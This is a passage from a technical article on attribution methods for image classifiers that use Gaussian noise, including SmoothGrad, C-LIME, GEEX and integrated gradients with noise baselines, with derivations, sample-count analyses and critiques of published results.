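Another way to get this map is to fit a linear function to the classifier's outputs, with the noise as the explanatory variable:

$$\min_{b,\,v}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon) - b - v\cdot\varepsilon)^2\big]$$

The noise has mean zero, so the best constant $b$ is the average score $f_\sigma(x)$. The best slopes are $v = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon]$, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. When the noise is independent across pixels, Σ is σ² times the identity matrix and $v$ is again the gradient of the smoothed model.

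This connects SmoothGrad with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that switches regions of an image on and off at random and fits a linear model to the outputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, by Agarwal and colleagues, analyses a continuous version called C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the features, gives every sample the same weight and drops LIME's penalty on complicated explanations. The paper proves that C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same explanation for noise with any invertible covariance matrix.

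The equivalence does not extend to standard LIME, which samples very different images. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found that the distance between LIME's samples and the original ImageNet photograph was about 0.7 times the length of the photograph as a vector.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes SmoothGrad and C-LIME as linear fits to the same noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad matches the classifier's gradients, while C-LIME matches its outputs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju also prove that if no linear model can reproduce the classifier, a linear explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood of the image is inaccurate in at least one other.

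The two methods need different numbers of samples. Let $d$ be the number of inputs, $t$ the tolerated error, $\delta$ the allowed chance of exceeding it, $G$ the largest length of the gradient and $C$ an unspecified constant. Agarwal and colleagues show that these numbers are sufficient:

$$n_{\text{SmoothGrad}} \ge C\,\frac{G^2}{t^2}\,\ln\frac{d}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{C-LIME}} \ge \frac{C\,d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\big(t\sigma^2,\ t\sigma^3/\lVert x\rVert,\ \lVert x\rVert,\ 1/\sigma^2\big)^2}$$

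SmoothGrad's bound grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, $d$, while C-LIME's grows slightly faster than $d$. With everything else fixed, increasing $d$ from 15 to 150,528 multiplies the C-LIME bound by more than 10,000.

Their experiments needed far fewer samples than the bounds suggest. They trained small neural networks on simulated data with 2 features, company accounts with 15 and online shopping records with 11. At σ = 1, the two explanations agreed after about 100 samples on all three datasets. SmoothGrad converged faster than C-LIME, and both converged faster with less noise. These results confirm the theorem but are little evidence about photographs, because 100 samples are several times the number of features in each dataset.

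The paper also proves that both maps change gradually as the input moves, but its limit of $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of distance is too small. For $f(x) = |x|$, where $G = 1$, the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of about $0.8/\sigma$ at $x = 0$, which exceeds the stated limit of $0.5/\sigma$. The rest of the result still holds, in that more noise makes the maps steadier and the limit does not depend on the number of pixels.

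### Why a photograph takes millions of queries

The basic formula wastes most of its samples. Even if the noise hardly affects the score, the formula multiplies the whole score by random numbers and relies on averaging to cancel them. This adds $f(x)^2/\sigma^2$ to the variance of a single sample, or 10,000 for a class score of 10 and a noise level of 0.1. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, note that the variance explodes as σ approaches zero. The standard remedy is to subtract the score of the original image:

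$$\frac{\big(f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x)\big)\,\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}$$

The average stays the same because $f(x)$ is a constant and the noise averages zero.

A linear score shows how much error remains. If the weights are $w$ and $\varepsilon = \sigma u$, where $u$ is standard normal noise, one sample for pixel $i$ is $(w\cdot u)\,u_i$. Its mean is $w_i$ and its mean square is $\lVert w\rVert^2 + 2w_i^2$, so

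$$\mathrm{Var} = \lVert w\rVert^2 + w_i^2$$

The noise level cancels. Most of the variance comes from the other pixels, whose noise also changes the score. Averaging $n$ samples divides the variance by $n$, so when every weight is 1, the estimate needs the following numbers of samples.

| Number of inputs | Variance of one sample | Noisy copies for a standard error of 0.1 | Queries when changing one input at a time |
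|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 1,700 | 17 |
| 784 | 785 | 78,500 | 785 |
| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 colour image) | 150,529 | about 15 million | 150,529 |

Averaging gradients of this score takes a single sample in every row, because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere.

With $n$ queries and $d$ inputs, the typical error of the whole map is $\sqrt{(d+1)/n}$ times the length of the true map, whatever the weights. With 5,000 queries and 150,528 inputs, it is 5.5 times that length.

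Irrelevant inputs can also score well above the standard error by chance. Suppose only 16 of the 150,528 inputs have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. The standard error after 1,700 samples is still about 0.1, but with so many irrelevant inputs, the highest score among them is about 0.4.

In the table, the method of finite differences, which changes one input at a time, needs far fewer queries than Gaussian averaging. Solving the regression exactly takes equally few queries for a linear score, but its matrix has about 23 billion entries for a full photograph. Berahas and colleagues compared these approaches as tools for optimisation. Their guarantee that the error stays below half the gradient's length requires more than 144 times as many samples for Gaussian averaging as for finite differences. They conclude that random directions have no advantage in standard optimisation algorithms.

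Attribution, though, may call for the smoothed gradient. Finite differences with a tiny step recover the plain gradient, including the local fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages away, so estimating the smoothed gradient would mean repeating them at many noisy copies of the image.

### Opposite pairs and larger features

A common way to reduce the error is to use each noise pattern twice, once with its sign reversed:

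$$\frac{f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x-\varepsilon)}{2\sigma^2}\,\varepsilon$$

Pairing cancels the constant $f(x)$ and any curvature that affects both copies equally. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 0$, where the correct attribution is zero, an unpaired sample has variance $15\sigma^2$ and a pair gives exactly zero. For a linear score, however, a pair has the same variance as one unpaired sample with $f(x)$ subtracted, and it needs two queries instead of one. Pairing therefore reduces the variance caused by curvature but not the variance caused by interference between pixels.

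Using fewer features reduces that interference. In *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation* (2021), Luo, Barut and Jin treated each patch of 8 × 8 pixels as one feature, so a 224 × 224 image has 784 features. With their budget of 6,000 queries, the error for a linear score of 784 inputs is about 36 per cent of the length of the map.

Tan and colleagues used regions of similar pixels instead of square patches. They tested stability on 100 ImageNet photographs by repeating each explanation with ten random seeds and measuring how many of the 20 highest-ranked regions the runs shared. With Gaussian noise, the explanations were stable after 200 to 400 samples. Standard LIME had an overlap of only about 0.4 out of 1 after more than 2,000 samples.

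Much of LIME's trouble comes from its default weights. With 20 regions, a sample that hides half of them has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, so the penalty on large coefficients shrinks them towards zero. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for sampling close to the image than for using Gaussian noise.

Patch noise is only sometimes more accurate than making a pixel map and adding up its scores within each patch. For a linear score whose weights are equal within each patch, the two approaches have exactly the same error. Patch noise has less error when positive and negative weights alternate, because they cancel within the patch before they can disturb the estimates for other patches. The grain in ordinary networks' gradient maps is this kind of alternation. However, a patch map cannot show which pixel within a patch mattered.

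### What correlated noise gives up

Noise can also vary smoothly across the image, so that neighbouring pixels become brighter or darker together. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big] = \Sigma\,\nabla f_\Sigma(x)$$

where $f_\Sigma$ is the classifier averaged over this correlated noise. Multiplying by Σ mixes each pixel's gradient with those of its neighbours. Suppose two pixels have weights 1 and 0 and their noise has variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The uncorrected scores are 1 and 0.9, so the irrelevant pixel looks almost as important as the relevant one.

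Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ restores the correct averages of 1 and 0, but it raises the variance of one sample for the irrelevant pixel to 5.3, compared with 1 for independent noise. The noise rarely moves the two pixels in different directions, so the outputs contain little information about which pixel matters. If their noise were identical, $\Sigma^{-1}$ would not exist and no number of queries could separate their effects. Smooth noise can estimate the effect of an area with few queries, but recovering the detail within it takes more queries than with independent noise.

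Even a corrected map changes with the type of noise, because the noise determines which images $f_\Sigma$ averages the classifier over. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method.

LEG (linearly estimated gradient) includes the $\Sigma^{-1}$ correction, but its noise is not smooth. Its proposed formula gives adjacent features a correlation of about −0.25, so neighbours tend to move in opposite directions and the noise has sharp jumps. A version called LEG-TV adds a penalty on differences between neighbouring scores. The penalty favours maps made of flat areas with few edges, so it blurs small details, while the noise is meant to help find the edges that remain.

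They state that the number of queries needed grows with the number of edges in the true map times the square root of the number of features. This omits a factor in their bound that also grows as the grid gets finer, so the support for the method comes mainly from its experiments.

LEG-TV and KernelSHAP were compared on 500 ImageNet photographs by masking the highest-ranked parts of each image until the network VGG-19 changed its prediction. A lower share of masked pixels suggests a better ranking. When masking shifted each pixel by 100 brightness levels, LEG-TV needed to mask 17.0 per cent of the image. KernelSHAP, a regression method similar to LIME but with different sample weights, needed 25.1 per cent. When masking used the image's average colour, KernelSHAP did better, with 7.4 per cent against 11.6 for LEG-TV. LEG without the penalty scored about the same as LEG-TV throughout. None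 of these comparisons changed only the correlation of the noise, so they do not show how much the correlation contributed.

### GEEX and black-box integrated gradients

Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, combined noise-based estimation with integrated gradients. Their method is called GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation). Each query picks a random point on the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the image and adds Gaussian noise there. With independent noise, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

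$$\frac{x_i - x'_i}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{f\big(x' + \alpha_k(x - x') + \varepsilon_k\big)\,\varepsilon_{k,i}}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Spreading the queries along the line means that one set of samples serves for both the integral and the gradient. GEEX also uses opposite pairs of noise, and the same noise patterns can serve for every image.

Cai and Wunder state that the sum of the attributions converges to $f(x) - f(x')$. Since each attribution is estimated for the smoothed model, the sum actually converges to $f_\sigma(x) - f_\sigma(x')$. These two values may be far apart for their handwritten digits, where they set σ to 1.

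GEEX was tested by deleting pixels in order of their scores and measuring the average fall in the classifier's confidence as a share of its original value, so a larger fall is better. Each method without access to gradients used 5,000 queries per image.

| Method | What it needs | Digits, pixels turned black | ImageNet, pixels blurred | ImageNet, pixels replaced by Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
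| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.943 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 0.884 | 0.378 | 0.856 |
| GEEX | Outputs | 0.947 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | Outputs | 0.910 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | Outputs | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Estimated gradient alone | Outputs | 0.883 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| Random order | Nothing | 0.309 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

On the digits, which have only 784 pixels, the estimated gradient matches SmoothGrad, in agreement with the theory. On ImageNet with Gaussian replacement, it scores well below SmoothGrad and slightly below a random order, as would be expected with too few queries. The blurred test is less informative about sampling error because SmoothGrad also scores below random there, despite using real gradients.

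GEEX does much better than the estimated gradient alone, and its score approaches that of integrated gradients as the number of queries grows. Some of its advantage may come from the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which requires no estimation. On ImageNet the baseline is a blurred copy of the image, so this factor is largest at edges and fine textures. Deletion in the blurred test also changes those pixels most. The comparison lacks a useful control, which would be to rank pixels by the size of this factor alone.

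For ImageNet, GEEX slightly blurs the noise before adding it, which gives the noise at adjacent pixels a correlation of about 0.6. Without a $\Sigma^{-1}$ correction, each pixel adjacent to a single important pixel would therefore receive a score about 60 per cent as large. Cai and Wunder acknowledge a trade-off between usefulness and correctness, and recommend the blur only for large images.

An earlier version of the paper used stronger smoothing, drawing noise on an 80 × 80 grid and stretching it to 299 × 299 pixels. Cai and Wunder gave three reasons: independent noise puts unnatural contrasts between neighbouring pixels, large images need too many samples, and pixel noise may leave enough of an object intact that the output barely changes. For a linear score, however, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the size of the image, not exponentially as they thought.

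In that version's deletion test, which turned pixels black, stretching the noise raised the estimated gradient's score on ImageNet from 0.903 to 0.945, close to SmoothGrad's 0.946. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, stretching lowered the score from 0.881 to 0.876. The small images had little sampling noise to remove, so the loss of detail outweighed the benefit of reducing noise.

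Two methods from 2025 move away from adding noise to individual pixels. *GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) estimates gradients in a space of stand-in variables, so it can explain models with any type of input. Its estimates are unbiased for Shapley values, a measure from game theory that averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added. It is also less wasteful than earlier sampling methods for these values.

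*Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to restrict the estimated gradient to changes that keep the image realistic. This addresses the objection that noisy photographs are unlike the classifier's training images. But the map then depends on what the diffusion model has learned about realistic images, so the explanation could omit an unusual feature that the classifier uses.

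## Using Gaussian noise as the baseline of integrated gradients

A noise baseline has no single colour for a pixel to match. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses a noisy copy of the image as the baseline, while Kavak and Wachinger use noise that is independent of the image. Averaged over many draws, the two baselines produce very different maps. In a linear classifier, a pixel's average attribution is its weight times its value with independent noise, but zero with image-centred noise.

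### Why one noise baseline is not enough

A single noise baseline has the same fault as a black one, in that pixels whose values are close to the baseline's get almost no attribution. With noise, these pixels are scattered across the image, and another draw would affect different ones.

In Kavak and Wachinger's baselines, clipping sets about 16 per cent of the values to exactly −1, the value for black. In a black object, these values match the image exactly, so a single baseline of this kind gives zero attribution to about one in six of the object's colour values.

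The remedy is to compute a map for each of many baselines and average the maps. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced this average under the name expected gradients. For baselines $x'$ drawn from a distribution $D$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

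The position α along the line is random too, so each baseline needs only one gradient. Completeness holds on average, meaning that the attributions sum to the class score of the image minus the average class score of the baselines.

Erion and colleagues wanted to control a network's attributions during training, when computing gradients along a full line for every image would take too long. They used training examples as baselines. On synthetic data, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures, though by small margins such as 3.731 against 3.667. They report a very low p-value, but their test treats the 18 measures as independent, and many are close variants of each other.

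With Gaussian noise as the distribution and full lines instead of single points, the method becomes what Kavak and Wachinger call Expected Gaussian IG. It has three steps:

1. Draw $M$ independent images of standard normal noise and clip them to the range from −1 to 1.
2. Compute integrated gradients along the straight line from each noise image to the photograph.
3. Average the $M$ maps.

They use 16 baselines with 100 intervals each, which takes 1,600 gradients. For a linear score with weight $w_i$, the attribution of a black colour value from one baseline has a mean of $-w_i$ and a standard deviation of $0.72|w_i|$. Averaging over 16 baselines reduces the standard deviation to $0.18|w_i|$. Using 1,600 baselines with one gradient each would reduce it to $0.018|w_i|$, because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere on the line from baseline to image. The advantage would be smaller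 for a real network, whose gradient varies along the line, and the user could no longer check completeness for each line.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, tested how much averaging helps, using uniform noise and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked blocks of each image with random values, one block after another, and measured the area under the curve of the class score. They also measured how rough the maps were, from the differences between neighbouring pixels at several scales. These are their results for the network DenseNet121:

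| Baseline | Area under the class-score curve (lower is better) | Roughness (lower is smoother) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.63 | 1.52 |
| 1 noise image | 21.51 | 1.62 |
| 5 noise images | 21.54 | 1.52 |
| 10 noise images | 21.46 | 1.45 |
| 20 noise images | 21.43 | 1.39 |

Averaging made the maps smoother but barely changed the ranking of the blocks. Each block contains 225 pixels, so much of the random error already cancels within a block. A test of individual pixels might show a larger benefit. The gap between the black and noise baselines may come partly from the test itself, because Goh and colleagues replaced the blocks with the same kind of noise they used as a baseline.

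### What independent noise measures

Suppose the baseline $z$ is unclipped Gaussian noise with mean zero. In a linear classifier, one baseline gives pixel $i$ the attribution $w_i(x_i - z_i)$, and the average over all baselines is $w_ix_i$. A baseline of all zeros gives the same result.

On a scale from −1 to 1, zero is mid-grey. Averaging over noise baselines therefore lets both black and white pixels receive attribution, but it can miss mid-grey pixels instead. In a linear classifier, a mid-grey pixel gets zero attribution however large its weight is. Clipping the noise doesn't change this, because the clipped noise is still symmetrical around zero.

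For other classifiers, write $u = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)z$ for a random point on the line from the noise to the image. Stein's lemma, the identity behind gradient estimates from outputs alone, splits the average attribution into two parts:

$$A_i = x_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(u)\right] - \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}(u)\right]$$

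The first part is the pixel's value times the average gradient as the image fades in from noise. The second depends on curvature, which is how fast the gradient for a pixel changes as that pixel changes. In a ReLU network, this means the curvature after noise has smoothed out the kinks. A mid-grey pixel gets only the curvature part, but it can still receive credit if making it either darker or lighter lowers the class score.

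Kavak and Wachinger's method resolves baseline blindness for dark objects, such as the ski mask in their example. The linear case shows that it doesn't do so in general, contrary to their claim. Their comparison of 15 methods lacks a plain mid-grey baseline, so it can't separate the benefit of randomness from the benefit of moving the average baseline from black to grey. The benefit of moving to grey could be large, because an average-colour baseline without noise did much better than an all-zero baseline in the earlier DiffID comparison.

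### What image-centred noise measures

With the image-centred baseline $x' = x + \varepsilon$, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ equals $-\varepsilon_i$, and a point on the line is $x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon$. Applying the same identity gives

$$A_i = -\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)\right] = -\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)\right]$$

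Only the curvature part remains. A linear classifier has no curvature, so every pixel gets zero attribution, including the one with the largest weight. Interactions between pixels also contribute nothing. If the class score is $x_1x_2$, both pixels get zero, because the score is linear in each pixel when the other is fixed.

The attributions sum to $f(x) - f_\sigma(x)$, the amount by which adding noise lowers the class score on average. A positive attribution therefore means that disturbing the pixel tends to lower the class score. This measures sensitivity, which differs from the pixel's contribution to the score. The sign does not show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

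*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* prints $\varepsilon$ instead of $-\varepsilon$ in its formula for this average. The derivation correctly defines $x' - x$ as $\varepsilon$, but integrated gradients multiplies by $x - x'$. The error reverses the sign of every attribution, but it has no visible effect on the article's maps because they show absolute values.

Goh and colleagues study a close relative, SmoothTaylor, which takes the gradient only at the noisy end of the line and averages $(x_i - z_i)\,\partial f(z)/\partial x_i$ over $z = x + \varepsilon$. This average equals $-\sigma^2$ times the curvature of the smoothed model, which is about twice the value for the full line when the noise is weak. Their theorem relating SmoothTaylor to SmoothGrad omits the same minus sign.

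A short calculation shows how much the methods differ for the class score $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2^2$ at the point (1, 1), where the score is 3. The noise is unclipped, with σ = 0.5, and black is zero.

| Method | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, independent noise baselines | 2 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
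| Integrated gradients, image-centred baselines | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies (SmoothGrad) | 2 | 2 | No fixed meaning |

Since $f$ is a sum of separate functions of $x_1$ and $x_2$, integrated gradients attributes to each variable the change in its own term from baseline to image. The term $x_2^2$ is 1 at the image and 0 at the black baseline, so the attribution to $x_2$ is 1. Over independent noise, $x_2^2$ averages $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, and the attribution falls to 0.75. Over image-centred noise it averages 1.25, which makes the attribution $-0.25$. The term $2x_1$ has the same average over image-centred noise as at the image, so the attribution to $x_1$ is zero.

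### Why image-centred maps can still show the object

Two practical details help to explain why published maps with image-centred baselines highlight objects, even though the exact average ignores everything linear.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* truncates its image-centred noise to the valid pixel range, so a white pixel can only have a darker baseline. On a scale from −1 to 1 with σ = 1, the average baseline for a white pixel is about 0.28. For a linear classifier, that pixel's average attribution is then 0.72 times its weight, whereas it would be zero without truncation. As σ grows, the truncated baseline approaches one that is independent of the image.

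The other is sampling error combined with absolute values. In a linear classifier, the average of $-w_i\varepsilon_i$ over $k$ baselines isn't exactly zero. Its typical size is

$$\frac{\sigma\,|w_i|}{\sqrt{k}}$$

This error is larger for pixels with larger weights. Taking absolute values discards the error's random sign, and adjusting the brightness for display hides how small it is, so the result looks like a speckled map of the weights' magnitudes. In a nonlinear network, the error grows roughly with the root-mean-square gradient over the noisy copies, which is the square root of what SmoothGrad-Squared computes. An absolute map can therefore outline an object even if the quantity it is meant to estimate is close to zero there.

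This may account for part of SmoothTaylor's success. Goh and colleagues ranked blocks by their average absolute attribution, so the random signs could not cancel within a block. With 100 to 200 noisy copies and σ between 0.3 and 0.7, SmoothTaylor scored 21.13 to 21.39 on DenseNet121, slightly better than the noise baselines. With only 10 copies, it scored 21.74, still much better than the black baseline's 23.63. They say the method averages out the network's fluctuating gradients. Two signed maps made with different noise would provide a simple check. If sampling error dominates, the signs of roughly half the pixels will differ between the maps.

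### The resemblance to SmoothGrad

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that expected gradients with image-centred noise looks much like a version of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy image. These are the two quantities inside the averages, with the missing minus sign restored:

$$-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon)$$

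Expected gradients takes the gradient at any point along the line, while SmoothGrad takes it only at the noisy copy. The two methods also multiply the gradient by different factors, and this difference matters much more. In the worked example, this version of SmoothGrad gives (2, 2.5), and expected gradients gives (0, −0.25). Most of the SmoothGrad result comes from the image's own pixel value times the gradient, a term that expected gradients lacks.

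The article uses the resemblance to suggest why SmoothGrad maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so once a network has used one pixel, the next adds little information. The network can therefore rely on a few pixels in each group, which would make the map speckled. Independent noise breaks this correlation, so each pixel's importance no longer depends on the information in its neighbours.

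The suggestion is incomplete because adding noise to a network's input does not change its weights. If a linear classifier puts all its weight on one pixel in a group, its gradient map has a single bright speck there under any kind of noise. Breaking the correlation between pixels could help only through the network's nonlinear responses, and the averaging of local gradient fluctuations already explains the smoother maps. Separating the two explanations would require comparing independent and correlated noise of the same strength.

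Myana and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether the correlation between neighbouring pixels matters. They tried 12 baselines with their method, ERIG, which divides each change in the class score along the path according to the pixels' squared gradients. One baseline shuffled the image's pixels, which destroys the correlation, and another scrambled the phases of the image's spatial frequencies, which normally preserves it. For ResNet101, the overlap between the map and the object's outline was 0.164 with shuffled pixels and 0.161 with scrambled phases. For EVA-02, a vision transformer, it was 0.052 and 0.058. Breaking the correlation made little difference in either network, although ERIG is not SmoothGrad and the two baselines also differ in other ways.

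### Ablation tests of the baselines

The same article compared its baselines on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly. The test replaced the highest-ranked pixels in each photograph with either the average colour or a blurred copy. It then tracked the class score as a share of its original value, with a faster fall suggesting a better ranking.

Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the article's other baselines. Uniform noise is the closest of the article's baselines to independent Gaussian noise. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test also replaced pixels with their blurred versions. The article doesn't list image-centred noise, at σ = 1, among the strong performers, which fits the derivation above.

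A second test masked a box of the image around each map's centre of mass, because the values of single deleted pixels can be inferred from their neighbours. All the baselines scored about the same, only slightly better than a map of random noise. The centre of mass of random noise is near the centre of the image, where objects in photographs also tend to be.

These tests don't settle which baseline is best. Every method used 500 samples, but averages over random baselines need more samples to converge than integrals from a constant baseline, so the random baselines may have been at a disadvantage. The tests also used only one noise level. The blurred baseline did well on the blurred test, which suggests that a ranking does better when the test removes pixels the same way its baseline does.

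### Is noise a fair stand-in for absence?

A common objection is that pixel noise looks nothing like the photographs a network was trained on. Goh and colleagues call uniform noise "an unseen outlier" and consider it no more meaningful as a baseline than a black image. If the network's gradients are unreliable on such images, a path that starts from one will include some of those gradients.

Using training images as baselines avoids starting from an unnatural image. It also gives absence a clear meaning, because a pixel whose value is unknown could have any value that occurs at that position in the training set. In a linear classifier, the average attribution is then the pixel's weight times the difference between its value and the average training value at that position. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a similar approach in particle physics, where averaging over recorded background events can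 give more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses an altered set of handwritten digits to show how training images can help as baselines. The brightness of the top left corner encodes the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9, and the network relies heavily on it. With training images as baselines, expected gradients highlights the corner. A black baseline cannot highlight the corner for the digit 0, because that corner is also black.

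However, even when the baseline is a training image, the path passes through images unlike any in the training set, because the halfway point between two photographs looks like a double exposure. Objects in the baseline images can also leave traces in the map unless the average covers many images.

Noise and training images also share a deeper problem. Sarpong and Commey distinguish marginal absence, which fills in missing features while ignoring the rest of the input, from conditional absence, which uses values that fit the features still present. The two agree only if the features are independent. A missing pixel in a killer whale's back could take any colour under the marginal definition, but would almost certainly be black under the conditional one. Conditional absence keeps the images realistic, but it gives little credit to a single pixel whose neighbours reveal its value. It also requires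 a model of which images are likely.

Evidence on the objection is mixed. Kavak and Wachinger found that one Gaussian baseline beat training-image baselines on six of nine average measures with a similar number of gradients. In one test by Myana and colleagues, replacing ERIG's default baseline of zeros with standard normal noise barely changed its overlap with the object for ResNet101, from 0.162 to 0.158, but cut it from 0.132 to 0.032 for EVA-02. A noise baseline can therefore suit one network and not another for localisation. EVA-02's score on a test that inserts the highest-ranked pixels first, however, rose from 0.591 to 0.612. ERIG has no factor $x_i - x'_i$, so it does not have ordinary baseline blindness and has less to gain from noise.

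Another objection is that a baseline can look empty to people without being neutral for the network. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, proposes using the input for which the network's class probabilities are most evenly spread. He also criticises baselines that preserve information about the image. This criticism applies to image-centred noise at low noise levels. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, similarly argue that a baseline should lie on the decision boundary.

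A baseline needs more than a neutral output, though. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant". Using that picture as the baseline would add artefacts of the change to the map. Independent noise avoids this problem because nobody has optimised it against the network, but its class score still needs checking. By completeness, the attributions sum to the image's score minus the baseline's.

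### Separating the baseline from the path

Some recent methods replace the straight line with a curved path from an image generator, in the hope that the images along the way will be more realistic. They usually change the baseline at the same time, from black to a noise image that the generator links to the photograph. Kavak and Wachinger separate these two changes by writing any path as

$$\gamma(t) = \underbrace{(1-t)\,x' + t\,x}_{\text{straight line}} + \underbrace{\xi_t}_{\text{bend}}, \qquad \xi_0 = \xi_1 = 0$$

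Here $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so changing the baseline $x'$ changes their total. Bending the path without moving its endpoints keeps the total the same and can only redistribute credit among pixels.

Bending the path changes the attributions only when pixels interact. If the class score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, $f(x) = b + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, the gradient for a pixel depends only on that pixel, which gets $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$ along any path. In the earlier example $f = x_1x_2$, where the pixels do interact, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) splits the credit equally. If $x_1$ moves first instead, its gradient is zero throughout because $x_2$ is still 0. All the credit then goes to $x_2$, which moves when $x_1$ is already 1.

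The shape of the path also affects baseline blindness. If every pixel changes steadily from its baseline value to its final value, a pixel that starts and ends at the same value never changes and receives no attribution. A curved path can take that pixel away from its value and back again, so the pixel can receive attribution.

Kavak and Wachinger tested the two changes separately with two generators, PixelDiT and a diffusion model from OpenAI. They ran each generator in reverse to find the noise image linked to each photograph, then changed one element at a time. Each count below covers 48 comparisons across three datasets, two classifiers and up to nine measures.

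| Change | PixelDiT: better / no clear difference / worse | Diffusion model: better / no clear difference / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Straighten the path but keep both ends | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
| Keep straight lines but swap the noise images between photographs | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Replace the generator's path with a straight line from fresh Gaussian noise | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

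Straightening the path clearly helped with the diffusion model but made no consistent difference with PixelDiT, whose paths are already straighter. Swapping noise images between photographs usually did no harm, so the link between a photograph and its own noise image does not explain the generators' reported gains. Fresh Gaussian noise did at least as well as the full procedure in most comparisons and needed no generator.

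These results are strong evidence that the two generators are not worth adding. They are weaker evidence against the objection that noise is unnatural, because the intermediate images in both generators are partly noise. The experiment compared curved and straight routes through noisy images, so it could not show whether a route through realistic photographs would work better.

Kavak and Wachinger call path design "overrated". With 1,600 gradients per image, averaging over 16 noise baselines beat averaging over 16 random paths from one noise baseline in 40 of 48 comparisons. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports results that favour path design. It uses a path that adds an image's coarse structure before its fine detail. With an all-zero baseline, this path scored 0.345 on DiffID, compared with 0.156 for the straight line, a larger gain than changing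 the straight line's baseline produced. Scores for this path also varied less across the zero, average-colour and blurred baselines, by 0.032 compared with 0.147 for the straight line.

The two findings are compatible, because the spectral comparison did not include a noise baseline. The path may matter a great deal with a black baseline but much less with a noise baseline. Testing the spectral path from independent Gaussian noise would show whether it still performs better.

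## Replacing part of an image or a layer with noise

Noise confined to one place can remove part of an image. The user replaces a region with Gaussian noise, leaves the other pixels alone and records how far the class score falls. If static over a dog's face lowers the score for "dog", the face gets credit for the difference. Write $x_{R\leftarrow z}$ for the image whose region $R$ now holds the noise $z$. The attribution is

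$$A_R = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(x_{R\leftarrow z})\big]$$

In a linear classifier, replacing region $R$ with noise lowers the score by an average of $\sum_{i\in R} w_i(x_i-\mu)$, where μ is the mean of the noise. A flat patch of colour μ gives the same result, as it does with independent noise baselines, so noise and a flat patch can give different results only when the classifier responds nonlinearly. Adding zero-mean noise to the region instead of replacing it gives an average change of zero, as image-centred baselines do.

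### Learning which region to remove

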